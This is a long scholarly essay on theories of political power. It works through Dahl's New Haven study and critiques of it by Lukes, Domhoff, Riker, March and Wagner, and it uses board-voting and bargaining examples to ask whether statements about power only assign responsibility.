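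Baldwin answers that Dahl had discussed both the control of agendas and the shaping of preferences. *Who Governs?* supports him on the second point. Dahl wrote there that "leaders also shape preferences", which made it extremely difficult, and probably impossible for the time being, to tell how far leaders were following citizens and how far citizens were following leaders. He expected leaders to shape preferences more when much the same people lead in every area, or when leaders agree on what they want, because citizens then get their information from one source and leaders can pool their means of persuasion. When leaders disagree and compete for support, citizens hear from several sides and are harder to lead.

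So Dahl's concept had room for Lukes's third dimension, and Dahl had an argument that this kind of power was weaker in New Haven than in a city with a united elite. But the argument depends on disagreement among the leaders. Redevelopment was the area with the most money at stake, and there Lee, the Chamber of Commerce, the largest bank and Yale all wanted to clear slums and rebuild the centre. Lee's Republican predecessor had been planning to do so as well. By Dahl's own reasoning, leaders should have had unusually strong influence over public opinion on redevelopment, but counting who proposed what could not show whether they did.

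Lukes also faces a difficulty, because people may go along with an arrangement for many reasons. He reproduces the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of possible reasons why subordinate groups comply. They may be resisting in secret, getting something in return, or lacking the means to rebel. Remaining unaware of their true interests is only one of the reasons on the list. To show that leaders had shaped New Haven's preferences, a critic would have to rule out the others and give some account of what people would have wanted if nobody had influenced them. That is also a counterfactual, and it is harder to assess than whether a bill would have passed without the President's speech.

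### Domhoff's re-study

G. William Domhoff, of the University of California at Santa Cruz, studied New Haven again in the 1970s and made the simpler charge that Dahl had got the facts wrong. He interviewed business leaders and planners, read the minutes of the Chamber of Commerce, and used the transcripts of Dahl's interviews, which Dahl gave him. He published his findings in *Who Really Rules?* (1978) and later added material from newly opened archives.

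Domhoff began with Dahl's lists of notables. He thought a debutante ball was a poor guide to the upper class, so he used membership in three social clubs instead. Forty-three per cent of Dahl's Economic Notables belonged to at least one of them. Domhoff also traced which companies shared directors and found that 24 of the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank, the best-connected firm in the city, were club members. These findings undermine Dahl's claim that the social and economic elites hardly overlapped, but they provide little evidence about power, since men who meet regularly at a club may still lose every vote that matters to them.

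Domhoff's criticism of the education study bears more directly on the count. Few notables had children in the city's schools, so they had little reason to care about eye tests or teachers' promotions, but they did care about taxes. A Board of Finance made up mostly of businessmen recommended the tax rate and prepared the school budget. The elected aldermen could raise the tax rate but not lower it, and could cut the budget but not increase it. Domhoff concludes that business had the schools in a "hammerlock". But Lee, as mayor, appointed the board, and Domhoff does not discuss whether he could have appointed others. That would determine whether the businessmen controlled Lee's spending or Lee had chosen men who would take the blame for low budgets.

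Most of the re-study concerns redevelopment. In Dahl's account, business leaders could not agree on a programme, and Lee had to coax and bargain with them to get one. Domhoff found that the plans were much older. A telephone company executive chaired the commission that hired a planner in 1941, and business leaders followed the work closely, as Domhoff reports in a supplement. In 1944 a local architect recommended replacing the housing in the Oak Street area with offices, roads and homes for professional people, which is roughly what happened there a decade later. According to the Chamber's minutes, its officers took Lee to lunch about two weeks after his election in 1953 and explained the whole programme to him, and he said he entirely agreed.

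Yale also mattered, because federal rules required the city to show that a private buyer would take the cleared land, and Yale offered to. Its president, Whitney Griswold, told Dahl that the mayor and Logue had repeatedly testified that the Oak Street project would have failed without that offer. When the city needed federal approval, city officials turned to Senator Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee who sat on the committee that oversaw the programme.

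Dahl credited the larger Church Street project, in the shopping district, to Logue, who drew its bold boundaries on a map late one night. But Logue had also told Dahl that officers of the First New Haven National Bank had said they would support the project only if the city did it properly. One of Logue's lawyers said the original plan had been modest and the bank had wanted something much bigger. Domhoff considers Dahl's account of this episode the least accurate interpretation in the book.

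He concludes that the bank and Yale ruled New Haven while Lee and Logue governed it. He shows that business leaders were eager for redevelopment before Lee took office, but admits that their eagerness doesn't prove they caused it. If Lee, the bank and Yale all wanted the city rebuilt, then its rebuilding cannot show which of them had the power to bring it about. Dahl's 1958 test excluded cases where the parties agree for that reason. The same problem applies equally to Dahl's own view of New Haven, since he took the success of redevelopment as a sign of Lee's influence.

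The useful episodes are those where the parties wanted different things, and their results are mixed. The city normally meant to lease land in the Church Street area, but the bank wanted to own its site and succeeded. The area's small shopkeepers wanted to stay and had to leave. Lee and Logue kept the Chamber from running the Citizens Action Commission by adding labour leaders and liberals, though ten of the original eighteen members still belonged to the Chamber. Yale wanted to build student housing at Oak Street and lost the site to a group of property developers. Yale and the Chamber each got some of what they wanted. These cases are too few to show who ruled, but they are the kind Dahl's test calls for.

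The programme's size is harder to explain on either account. By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 in federal grants per resident, more than twice as much as Newark, the next highest. Dahl attributed this to the skill of Lee and his staff. Domhoff credits Yale and Senator Bush, and points out that even without New Haven, Connecticut received $132 per resident, second only to Alaska. That is decent evidence of help across the state, but it doesn't explain why New Haven did so much better than its neighbours. The comparison is rough, though, because the state figure includes people in places with no programme. A combination of energetic local officials and a powerful ally in Washington would explain both figures.

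Domhoff also blames Dahl's method. Dahl's main informants on redevelopment were Lee and Logue, who spoke to him in 1957 and 1958 about events several years old and had good reason to claim credit. Domhoff thinks researchers can rarely reconstruct decisions properly until the documents become available. He is persuasive here, because the Chamber's minutes corrected an account on which several interviewees had agreed. Elsewhere Domhoff says that Dahl had a "single-operation" definition of power. This is unfair, because Dahl used several measures and had warned against confusing any of them with the concept of power.

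Studying decisions did not always produce the pluralist answer, though critics have also wondered whether it was bound to. Domhoff reports in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* that later researchers studied decisions in Atlanta and agreed with Hunter that business leaders dominated the city, and that a study of Dallas reached the same conclusion with every method it used. The pluralists answered that Southern cities were unusual.

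### What a successful proposal proves

Even with perfect records, someone would still have to decide how much power a success shows. Morriss gives the example of Sydney Silverman, a British member of parliament who sponsored a bill to abolish hanging. The bill was going to fail until the government rearranged the parliamentary timetable so that it could pass. In a count like Dahl's, Silverman would get credit for initiating a successful proposal. Morriss says Silverman was energetic but lacked the power to get his bill through on his own.

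Lee may have been in a similar position. Morriss cites an account of New Haven in the mid-1960s in which the rebuilding of the centre seemed likely to fail until Lee persuaded Macy's to open a department store there. One of his administrators later admitted that it would have been "just awful" without Macy's. The mayor initiated and completed the deal, which took skill. But Macy's could have refused, and a count of initiations would not show that.

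This doesn't make Silverman or Lee powerless. The government might never have got round to abolishing hanging if Silverman had not brought in his bill. If so, he made a difference and, on Dahl's definition, had some power over the outcome, but it would be a mistake to credit him with all of it. Baldwin's point that Dahl's critics attacked a measure and not his concept holds here, since Dahl's own measure M would have revealed the problem. If Silverman pressed for the bill, its chance of passing was high with the government's help and low without it.

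Vetoes are no easier to count. Morriss complains that Dahl never says what a veto is, and takes it to mean that one person, or at least a minority, stops a measure from passing. He thinks the true counterpart of starting a successful proposal would be starting successful opposition to one. A person can do either of these without the other. For example, a citizen may organise a successful campaign against a new road without any formal right to stop it, and the official who signs the refusal may not have opposed the road until the protesters arrived.

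The count leaves out whose vote decided each outcome. Suppose that on the board of three, Member 1 makes ten proposals in a year and votes for all of them, Member 2 votes against all of them, and the chair votes for six and against four. Six pass, so the count gives Member 1 six successful initiations and the chair four vetoes. Yet the chair's vote settled all ten outcomes. Member 2 opposed the four proposals that failed, but they would have failed however he voted.

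By the next year, Member 1 has learned what the chair likes and makes ten proposals that the chair supports, all of which pass. Member 1's score rises to ten and the chair's falls to zero, although the rules have not changed and the chair could have stopped any of the proposals. Someone who knew only the scores would think that power had moved from the chair to Member 1.

The scores would still refute some claims. If a newspaper had reported that the chair thought up everything the board did, the record of who made the proposals would prove it wrong. Similarly, on Dahl's evidence, the notables did not originate or openly block the school policies he studied in New Haven, which is evidence against the claim that the same few businessmen start and stop everything in a city. But we cannot tell from their low score whether they would have lost if they had tried to stop something, or whether nobody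 had proposed anything they would have bothered to stop.

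## Wagner's critique of 1969 and the preferences behind dependence

The count of successes in New Haven recorded who proposed and blocked things, but not how far each result depended on them. Suppose a researcher filled that gap by learning what every banker, alderman and voter wanted, what each of them did, and which rules turned their actions into decisions. She could then work out what would have happened if any of them had acted differently. It isn't obvious that she would have anything left to discover about who had power.

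Wagner's critique of Dahl, "The Concept of Power and the Study of Politics", is the opening chapter of the 1969 anthology by Bell and colleagues. Wagner concluded that a statement about who has power only assigns responsibility for a joint result, and based this conclusion on preferences. An outcome depends on one person partly because of what other people want, so it seems odd to treat the dependence as something that person has.

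### Riker and March on what power explains

Five years earlier, Riker had traced the disagreement about power to a disagreement about causes. He compared five formal definitions of power, by Shapley and Shubik, Dahl, Karlsson, the political scientist James March and the social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright. He found at least four distinct meanings among them, some of which conflict, so he doubted that a more general definition could combine them.

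Riker thought that most people understand a cause as a recipe, an idea he took from the philosopher Douglas Gasking. We can make iron glow by heating it, so we say that heat causes the glow. In the same way, a policeman can make drivers turn by ordering them to. But a recipe works only while everything else stays the same. In Riker's example, a monopolist raises the price of a good by restricting the supply, but demand can change by itself and move the price too.

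Demand is what buyers want and will pay for, so the monopolist's recipe leaves out a set of preferences when it leaves out demand. Riker did not pursue this point.

Riker wrote that some scientists had responded to the weakness of recipes by trying to do without causes altogether, while others had redefined a cause as a necessary and sufficient condition. Most, he thought, had probably never given up recipes entirely, especially in social science. Under the new definition, A causes B if B occurs when, and only when, A has occurred. A full explanation of the robbery would include the gun and the threat, but also the shopkeeper's knowledge of the combination and his wish to live. Riker thought people easily overlook such conditions when they picture one aggressive person and one passive one, and he pointed out that person A's power over person B also requires B to exist.

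Karlsson's definition, on which A has power over B if A can make B much better or worse off, fitted the recipe idea. Shapley and Shubik's voting-power index came close to the idea of a full explanation, because it accounts for the whole outcome and divides the power over it among all the voters. Riker placed Dahl in between. Dahl started with one person getting another to do something, which is a recipe, but also insisted that researchers describe the base, means and scope. Riker interpreted this requirement as an attempt at a full explanation, and thought it made Dahl's definition ambiguous.

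He admired March's struggle with the same problem. In 1957 March proposed comparing people's influence by how far their choices narrow the possible outcomes. On the board of three, where a proposal needs the chair and at least one of the two members, a no from the chair leaves one possible outcome. A no from Member 1 leaves two, since the chair and Member 2 may still pass the proposal. A yes from anyone also leaves two. By March's test, the chair therefore has more influence than a member, regardless of what anyone on the board wants. But the test leaves out how likely the remaining outcomes are, so it gives the same result for a board whose members always vote together as for one whose members always disagree.

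Riker tried to build an index on the idea of necessary conditions, and the attempt led him back to preferences. He used three voters with 50, 49 and 1 votes, who stand in the same position as the chair and the two members. The voters join a coalition one at a time until it has a majority, and they can do so in six possible orders. The voter with 50 belongs to the winning coalition in all six orders, and each of the others belongs to it in four. That makes 14 memberships, so Riker gave the large voter 6/14, or 3/7, of the power and the others 2/7 each. This gives the smaller voters more credit than the idea of necessary conditions supports, because when the large voter arrives last, the coalition needs only one of the other two. Shapley and Shubik count only the voter whose arrival completes the majority, which gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

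To get from his figures to theirs, Riker had to assume that a voter gains a utility of 1 from arriving at the decisive moment and nothing from arriving at any other. He worked out only one example but conjectured that this holds in general. If he was right, even an index that seems to use only the voting rules contains an assumption about what voters value.

Riker admitted that he first wanted to banish the concept of power altogether. He expected little sympathy from his colleagues, so he asked instead that every definition state which kind of cause it relies on, and recommended revising the usual definition towards full explanation. In *The Power of Power* (1966), March more bluntly called power a disappointing concept that gives little help in understanding complex systems of social choice. It might disappoint a researcher because, if the supposedly strongest person in a city loses a vote,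 one can always say that he didn't try, and then the claim that he was the strongest has predicted nothing.

### From Dahl's definition to other people's preferences

Neither Riker nor March had denied that some people have power. To get from their complaints to a conclusion like Wagner's, one has to show that a full explanation does not need the concept of power. The following argument is a reconstruction, and its steps and examples may not be Wagner's.

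Wagner's critique begins with Dahl's definition of power. If A has power over B, then B's behaviour depends on what A does, and Dahl's measure M gives the amount. The definition doesn't explain why B's behaviour depends on A. In Dahl's example, the President's promise of judgeships to five key senators works because they want to be judges. If all five much preferred to stay in the Senate, the President would have the same right to appoint judges and could make the same promise, but the promise would have no effect.

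So an explanation of the senators' behaviour has to include what they want, what the President can offer, and what they believe about him, since they won't trade their votes for a promise they expect him to break. From these facts we can already predict how they would vote with and without the promise. Adding that the President has power over them does not improve the prediction. On this argument, "power" is a name for the dependence, which we explain by people's preferences, beliefs and options.

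Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), had already described a case in which one order has three different results. An armed sentry guarding a military base orders each of three approaching men to halt or be shot. The first, a man in uniform, halts, but he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one. The second has come to sabotage the base, so he rushes the gate and dies. The third wants to die but cannot bring himself to commit suicide, so he ignores the order and lets the sentry shoot him.

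Bachrach and Baratz denied that the sentry exercised power over any of the three. The soldier obeyed because of his own values, and the saboteur didn't obey. In the third case, they thought the dead man had exercised power over the sentry by using the sentry's threat to get what he wanted. The sentry's rifle, order and willingness to shoot are the same each time, so the differences come from the intruders.

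Dahl's measure gives somewhat different answers. If all three men would have walked on had the sentry kept quiet, the sentry's M over the soldier is 1, since the order stops him. The measure agrees with Bachrach and Baratz only if we compare an order backed by a rifle with an order alone, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The sentry's M over the other two men is 0 under either comparison. But each of the three intruders has an M of 1 over whether the sentry fires, because the sentry fires if the intruder keeps walking and otherwise does not. By Dahl's measure, the saboteur has as much power over the sentry as the man who wants to die. Of these two, Bachrach and Baratz give power over the sentry only to the man who wants to die, and he differs from the saboteur only in wanting the sentry to fire.

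Whether the order succeeds depends on what the intruders want, and the argument against Dahl needs only this dependence. What the dead man wanted determines whether his effect on the sentry counts as power under Bachrach and Baratz's definition. Even someone who thinks power has nothing to do with getting what one wants has to explain why the soldier stopped and the saboteur did not.

### One fixed vote on the board

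The intruders' preferences affect their own actions, but on a committee one person's preferences can change how much depends on somebody else. Suppose again that the three people on the board vote independently, each with an even chance of voting yes. The chair's M over whether a proposal passes is 0.75, and each member's is 0.25. Now suppose Member 2 becomes an enthusiast and votes yes on everything.

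A proposal now always passes if the chair votes yes, because Member 2 supplies the second vote, and always fails if the chair votes no. The chair's M has therefore risen from 0.75 to 1. Member 1's M has fallen from 0.25 to 0, because however he votes, a proposal passes only when the chair supports it, which happens half the time. Both values changed even though the rules stayed the same and neither the chair nor Member 1 did anything.

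If Member 2 instead votes no on everything, a proposal passes only if the chair and Member 1 both vote for it. The chair's M falls to 0.5 and Member 1's rises to 0.5, so they have equal M even though only one of them is the chair.

| How Member 2 votes | Chair's M | Member 1's M | Member 2's M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes half the time | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always yes | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

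Member 2's own figure never moves. His vote matters when the chair says yes and Member 1 says no, which has a probability of 0.25 however he himself is inclined to vote. The general formulas show why. Write c, m₁ and m₂ for the probabilities that the chair, Member 1 and Member 2 vote yes. Then

chair's M = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

Member 1's M = c(1 − m₂)

Member 2's M = c(1 − m₁)

No one's own probability appears in the formula for his M. As long as the three vote independently, the voting rule and the likely votes of the other two determine how much depends on each of them. This is the clearest support for the idea behind Wagner's critique. If Member 2 stops being hard to please, the chair's M rises to 1, and an observer may wrongly conclude that the chair has taken over the board.

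In the example, anyone who knows the rule and Member 2's habit can predict that proposals will pass exactly when the chair supports them. Telling this person that the chair has power over the board adds no information.

It would help a newcomer with a proposal, though, who wants to know whom to persuade. "Talk to the chair" is good advice even if he never learns why. Similarly, someone who knew the motion of every molecule in a room would learn nothing from a thermometer, but nobody knows that, and nobody knows the preferences of everyone in New Haven. Since a summary adds nothing to complete knowledge, there is good reason not to treat it as another cause beside the preferences and rules it summarises, but that hardly justifies giving it up.

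### Why an ability can depend on others

A defender of the ability view can accept all these figures. A woman who speaks Finnish can make herself understood in Helsinki and perhaps not in Lisbon. Her success depends on her listeners knowing Finnish, which they learned without her help. The ability is still hers, and when we say she has it we are describing her as well as the population of Helsinki. All abilities depend on circumstances, and some depend on other people. The shopkeeper's wish to live and the senators' ambitions are circumstances of this kind.

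In *On the Concept of Power*, Guido Parietti calls power the "modal concept of politics", meaning that it concerns what is possible, and complains that scholars have reduced the question of what power is to the question of how it works. On this distinction, the senators' ambitions help to explain how the President's power works. Showing that his power *consists* in their ambitions would take a further argument.

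After this reply, a defender of the ability view has to choose between two meanings of power. The Finnish speaker in Lisbon still knows the language but can't make herself understood there. Likewise, the chair of a board with two stubborn opponents still has his vote and his veto but has no chance of getting anything passed. If power means what the chair keeps, M is a poor measure of it, because M rises and falls with other people's moods. M is a reasonable measure if power means what he can do as things stand, but then the defender has to accept that an improvement in Member 2's mood can make the chair more powerful.

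Brian Barry chose something close to the first. In the passages that Lukes and Haglund quote, he describes an actor's power as his "ability to overcome resistance", whether or not anyone resists. Barry says an actor has more power if he can still settle the outcome under a wider range of unfavourable preferences among the others. The definition still refers to preferences, but to ones the others might hold rather than ones that particular people actually hold.

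This gives a clear ranking on the board. The chair can win against either member alone and can block a proposal that both support, whereas Member 1 never wins against the chair without Member 2's help. So the chair can overcome more opposition than Member 1. This remains true when Member 2 votes yes on everything, because his enthusiasm affects which situations arise without changing what the chair could do in each.

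Barry's approach answers the charge that power is only a pattern of actual preferences. It works less well outside committees, where no rule limits the situations one has to consider. One shopkeeper might rather die than open his safe, and another might open it if asked politely. If every imaginable shopkeeper counts equally, a gun may seem to give a robber little power. In practice it seems to give him a great deal, because most people want to live. A sensible measure has to give more weight to common preferences than to strange ones, so it again depends partly on what people actually want.

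There is also a practical drawback. Member 1 could settle the outcome if the chair said yes and Member 2 said no, but this ability will not help him this year if Member 2 never says no. A lobbyist with a limited budget should ignore Member 1 and look at M under people's current preferences.

The argument from preferences is right that dependence on an actor usually has sources outside that actor, and that a change in other people's wishes can suddenly create or remove it. But the actor may still have some ability of its own. The chair's vote counts for more than the others under the rule, and no facts about what the members want could replace that rule in the explanation.

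### Wagner on trade and war

Wagner returned to dependence in his 1988 article on trade and political influence. He doesn't cite the 1969 chapter in the notes, but the argument is similar in structure. Wagner argued that, contrary to what many scholars held, a country does not gain political power over a trading partner just because the partner needs the relationship more. The less dependent country gets a political concession only if both countries do better by exchanging economic benefits for that concession than by bargaining over the economic gains alone.

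In an invented example, a large country and a small one together gain 100 from trade. The small one needs the trade badly, so it has accepted poor terms that give the large one 70. The large country also wants the small one to close the office of a rebel movement. The small country would lose the equivalent of 5 by closing it, and the large country values the closure at 3. The large country can threaten to stop trading, but it has already used its strong position to get its 70. To get the closure as well, it would have to improve the small country's terms by at least 5, more than the closure is worth to it. If it valued the closure at 8, it could offer 6 and both would gain.

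The outcome depends on whether the concession is worth more to the side receiving it than the other side loses by making it. The 70 to 30 split makes no difference, so the conclusion would be the same if the small country had the 70. Wagner needed only one assumption from bargaining theory for this, that the two sides do not settle for a deal when another would be better for both. He didn't deny that need affects the economic terms. The needier bargainer can expect to do worse if both are equally patient, but the less needy one may be more impatient.

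Wagner was criticizing the economist Albert Hirschman, who had studied trade between Nazi Germany and Eastern Europe in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Germany paid more than world prices for East European goods, and some readers thought Hirschman meant only that it had bought influence with subsidies. That claim would be consistent with Wagner's analysis, but Wagner pointed out that Hirschman denied subsidies were necessary and found the elements of power even in "harmless" trade between large and small countries. Wagner thought this was a mistake, because a difference in need does not by itself give the large country anything beyond better terms of trade.

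By Dahl's M, the large country has power over the small one in the sale of a concession, since the small country closes the office only because of the offer. The small country also has power over the large one, which pays only because its partner will close the office. Asking which of them really has the power seems pointless here, which lends some support to Wagner's earlier suspicion of the word "power".

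Yet he kept using it. The 1988 title includes "bargaining power", and in a note on oil he warned against equating bargaining power with market power, because governments may value trade differently from buyers and sellers. In a shortage, for example, a government that rations oil may be more anxious to keep supplies coming than the market price suggests, and the foreign supplier then has more bargaining power than market power. The supplier gains this extra power without doing anything, much as the chair gained from Member 2's enthusiasm.

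Wagner listed several of the model's limits. It has only two countries, and each knows what the other wants. He thought adding more countries would, if anything, weaken the effect of unequal need, but admitted that bargaining among many was hard to analyse. A more basic difficulty is that a government may not have preferences in the way a person does. Suppose one minister ranks free trade first, a tariff second and an embargo third. Another ranks them tariff, embargo, free trade, and a third embargo, free trade, tariff. By majority vote the cabinet prefers free trade to a tariff, a tariff to an embargo, and an embargo to free trade. Wagner acknowledged that a large literature on collective choice suggests it may be impossible to attribute preferences to governments at all, and he treated the question as open. This problem is more serious for the preference view than for the ability view,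 because one can list what a government is able to do without knowing what it wants.

In *War and the State* (2007), Wagner applied bargaining to war and rejected the sharp distinction that scholars commonly draw between conflict among states and conflict within them. In the book's third chapter, as summarised by an online account also titled *War and the State* (2025), states emerge from roving predators who sell protection from other predators and from themselves, and violence is a way of changing what the parties expect to happen if they fail to agree.

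The Nash solution, a standard result in bargaining theory, shows how a threat of violence can change a bargain without changing what anyone wants. It predicts that two parties will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. Two lords who are dividing 100 in tolls, and who get nothing if they quarrel, will take 50 each. Suppose one lord becomes able to burn the other's villages if the talks fail, which would cost the victim 20 and himself 10. The solution then gives 55 to the lord who can burn villages and 45 to his neighbour, and no village is burned. Both lords still want as much of the 100 as they can get. The division changed because of what one of them is able to do, so preferences alone cannot explain it.

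But the 20 also depends on how much the victim minds losing his villages. If he minded half as much, each lord would stand to lose 10 from a quarrel, and the division would go back to 50 each.

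## Whether saying who has power only says who is responsible

Even if preferences, beliefs and options already explain an outcome, people still ask who had the power. Wagner argued that they are assigning responsibility for collective acts such as laws, wars and policies, which involve many people. For a tax, legislators have to vote for it, officials have to collect it and citizens have to pay it, and a war requires soldiers as well as a president.

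Wagner's claim has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version is that assigning responsibility is one thing people do when they say who has power, and hardly anyone would disagree. For example, someone who says that Lyndon Johnson had the power to end the Vietnam War is often blaming him for not ending it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* includes wars and legislatures' failures to act among its examples.

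On the strong version, people use statements about who has power only to assign responsibility. "Johnson had the power to end the war" would then hold Johnson responsible without adding any fact about him to a full history of the war. If that were right, the ability view and the preference view would both be mistaken, because "power" would not refer to anything that abilities or preferences could explain.

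### Two unanimous votes

Responsibility for a joint act is hard to divide even when we know everything about the act. Suppose a board has a chair and two other members, and a proposal needs the votes of the chair and at least one member to pass. If all three vote yes, Member 1 can truthfully say that the proposal would have passed without him, and so can Member 2. If all three vote no, the proposal would still have failed had the chair alone voted yes, because it had no member's vote, or had one member alone voted yes, because the chair opposed it. So if people are responsible only for what would not have happened without them, nobody is responsible for the defeat.

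Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, describe a rescue with the same difficulty. Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Two people would be enough to lift the trunk, but all three lift it. No single walker's effort was sufficient or necessary, yet it would be absurd to conclude that none of them helped to free the jogger.

Their solution is what legal theorists call the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. To apply it, one picks a group of acts that actually happened and were together enough to produce the result. If the group would not have been enough without the act in question, that act was a cause.

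When all three vote yes, the votes of the chair and Member 1 are enough to pass the proposal, but the chair's vote alone is not. Member 1's vote is therefore a cause of its passing, and by the same reasoning so is Member 2's. The chair's vote is a cause too, since no group of votes is enough without it. When all three vote no, the chair's vote alone is enough to defeat the proposal, so it is a cause. The two members' votes are also enough together, but neither is enough alone, so each is a cause too.

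### How much each person contributed

The test counts everyone as a cause in both votes, so it doesn't show who contributed most. Lawyers often speak of the "main" or "principal" cause of a harm, but Braham and van Hees complain that nobody has explained what makes such a statement true. They grant that causation does not come in degrees for each particular contribution, but argue that an act can make several contributions to one result, and that these can be added up.

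On the board, we can count the groups of votes in which each vote was necessary. When all three vote yes, three groups are enough to pass the proposal: the chair with Member 1, the chair with Member 2, and all three together. The chair's vote is necessary in all three groups. Member 1's vote is necessary only in the first, because in the group of three the chair and Member 2 could pass the proposal without him. Likewise, Member 2's vote is necessary only in the second. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the chair's share is 3/5 and each member's is 1/5. Braham and van Hees favour a measure that generalizes a known voting-power index, and that index gives the same shares here.

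| Chair's vote | Member 1's vote | Member 2's vote | Result | Chair's share | Member 1's share | Member 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| No | No | No | Fails | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Passes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | Fails | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Writers on causation usually add that the sufficient group must contain nothing superfluous, which would exclude a group of the walkers and a child who was picking up twigs nearby. The child would not count as a cause anyway, but the restriction changes the shares. When everyone votes yes, only the two pairs of the chair and one member would remain, and the chair's share would fall to 1/2. When everyone votes no, only the chair alone and the two members together would remain, and each person's share would be 1/3. It is hard to believe that the chair, who could have defeated the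 proposal alone, contributed no more than a member who needed help. Braham and van Hees also prefer to measure contributions without the restriction.

The shares describe one vote, so they are a poor guide to what anyone can do. Member 1 votes no in both the second and fourth rows of the table. He is a cause of the defeat in the second row but not in the fourth, where Member 2 has changed sides and the chair's vote alone causes the defeat. If blame followed these shares exactly, Member 1 could escape it because a colleague changed sides.

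The count also depends on what one treats as a single act. Braham and van Hees imagine two firms that pollute a river. One emits two toxins and the other emits a third, and the harm requires all three. If we count firms, they contributed equally, but if we count toxins, the first contributed twice as much. The underlying idea that causation comes in degrees is also controversial, and Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) examine it in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*.

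The test also has a problem with timing. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) describes an assassin who injects a victim with a fatal poison, and a second assassin who shoots the victim dead before the poison works. The injection passes the test because it was enough to ensure the death, but the bullet killed the victim. The test therefore needs an extra condition to exclude an act when something else brings about the outcome first. This makes no difference on a board whose members all vote at once, but it might in a war or a long negotiation.

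Abizadeh uses the test against Dahl. In another of his cases, three assassins push a car over a cliff with a man tied up in the trunk, though any two could have done it. No single assassin was decisive, because the other two would have killed the man anyway, but each helped to kill him. Abizadeh concludes that each exercised some power together with the others, and that Dahl and his followers overlook such power when they require that B "would not otherwise" have acted as he did.

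That objection to Dahl's wording is fair if we apply the wording to a finished event and hold everyone else's actions fixed. It is weaker against his measure M, which at even chances gives Member 1 some power over the result even though his vote may turn out not to matter.

### Causing something and answering for it

Braham and van Hees warn against confusing a share of causation with a share of responsibility. Their later paper *Voids or Fragmentation* sets three conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome. First, the person must be capable of acting intentionally and telling right from wrong, which excludes a sleepwalker. Second, the person's act must have been a cause of the outcome by the NESS test. Third, the person must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome. A bank teller is not responsible for a robbery if he could not have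 stopped it, or could have done so only by seriously risking his life.

The alternative does not have to prevent the outcome. If all three board members voted yes, Member 1 could have voted no instead. The proposal would still have passed, but he would not have helped to pass it. By these conditions he is responsible for its passing, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that his vote was unnecessary.

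People can also be responsible for different features of one decision. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, a committee must appoint Ben, Alice or Charlie to a job in economics. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chairman breaks it in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped to produce the tie and could have voted for the econometrician, so she is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, but not for the appointment of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a man but not of a social choice theorist, and the chairman is responsible for both.

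Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator either divides responsibility in this way or leaves nobody responsible for some outcomes. This gives Wagner some support. A newspaper that names one person as the power behind a committee's decision is usually simplifying, since a full answer requires identifying who was responsible for each part of it.

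The philosopher Philip Pettit thought that committees could produce outcomes for which nobody was responsible. Suppose that three judges vote on three questions and will convict only if a majority answers yes to each. The first judge says no only to the first question, the second only to the second, and the third only to the third. Every question gets two yes votes, so the court convicts, although each judge thinks the defendant should go free. Pettit held that we cannot blame any of them for a verdict they all opposed.

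That seems too quick, because every yes vote in this example was necessary. Any judge could have prevented the conviction by answering no to one more question. This may not have been a reasonable alternative, since he would have had to vote against his honest opinion. But nobody doubts that each judge was *able* to prevent the conviction. The dispute is about whether we should hold them responsible for not doing so.

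The bank teller raises a similar problem for the strong version of Wagner's claim. People excuse him because he had no power to stop the robbery. If "he had no power to stop it" meant only "he is not responsible for it", the excuse would repeat that he is not responsible without giving a reason for it. Yet it is a good excuse, and we could check it by finding out whether he had an alarm within reach.

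Even if "power" only sums up facts such as the alarm and the robber's gun, a summary of what the teller was able to do still describes his situation, which is inconsistent with the strong version.

Responsibility can also exist without power over the outcome. Lukes points out that a company officer may be legally responsible for its bankruptcy because of his position, even if he had no part in causing it. To find out who could have saved the company, an investigator would need to know more than who was legally responsible.

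### Asking about power without blaming anyone

In his book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, which both Lukes and Abizadeh use, Morriss gives three reasons for wanting to know who has power. One is moral and close to Wagner's, that people want to know whom to blame or praise. Another is practical, since people who want something need to know what they can do and what others can do for or against them. Lukes quotes Barry's remark that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. It would waste its money if it bribed the minister whom everyone blames for a policy and he had no say in it.

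Practical questions about power usually concern what someone could do in the future, before there is anything to hold them responsible for. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, observes that a threat to kill or imprison someone can influence him only if he believes the person making it could carry it out. The shopkeeper who looks at the robber's gun is judging the robber's power. He may also blame the robber, but he opens the safe because of what he expects to happen if he refuses. Gilabert defines power as the extent to which an agent can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs, and he intends the definition to be used for description as well as moral judgement.

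A defender of the strong version could appeal to responsibility for future events, and say that "the robber has the power to kill the shopkeeper" means that the robber would be responsible if the shopkeeper died. But the shopkeeper might die of an unknown heart condition before the robber says a word, and then the robber would not be responsible. To exclude such cases, the defender has to specify that the robber would be responsible if he *chose* to kill the shopkeeper and did so. This relies on the robber being able to kill him, which is the fact the translation was supposed to replace.

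Morriss's remaining reason for asking who has power is to judge a society. We may want to know how far its citizens are free from one another's power, and how far they can meet their own needs. In such judgments, the people who have power may not be the people who are responsible. Abizadeh's example is John Stuart Mill, who objected to the arbitrary power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill could not get rid of this power without a change in the law, and he may have refused to use it. He still had power over her, which consisted in what he could have made happen if he had wanted to.

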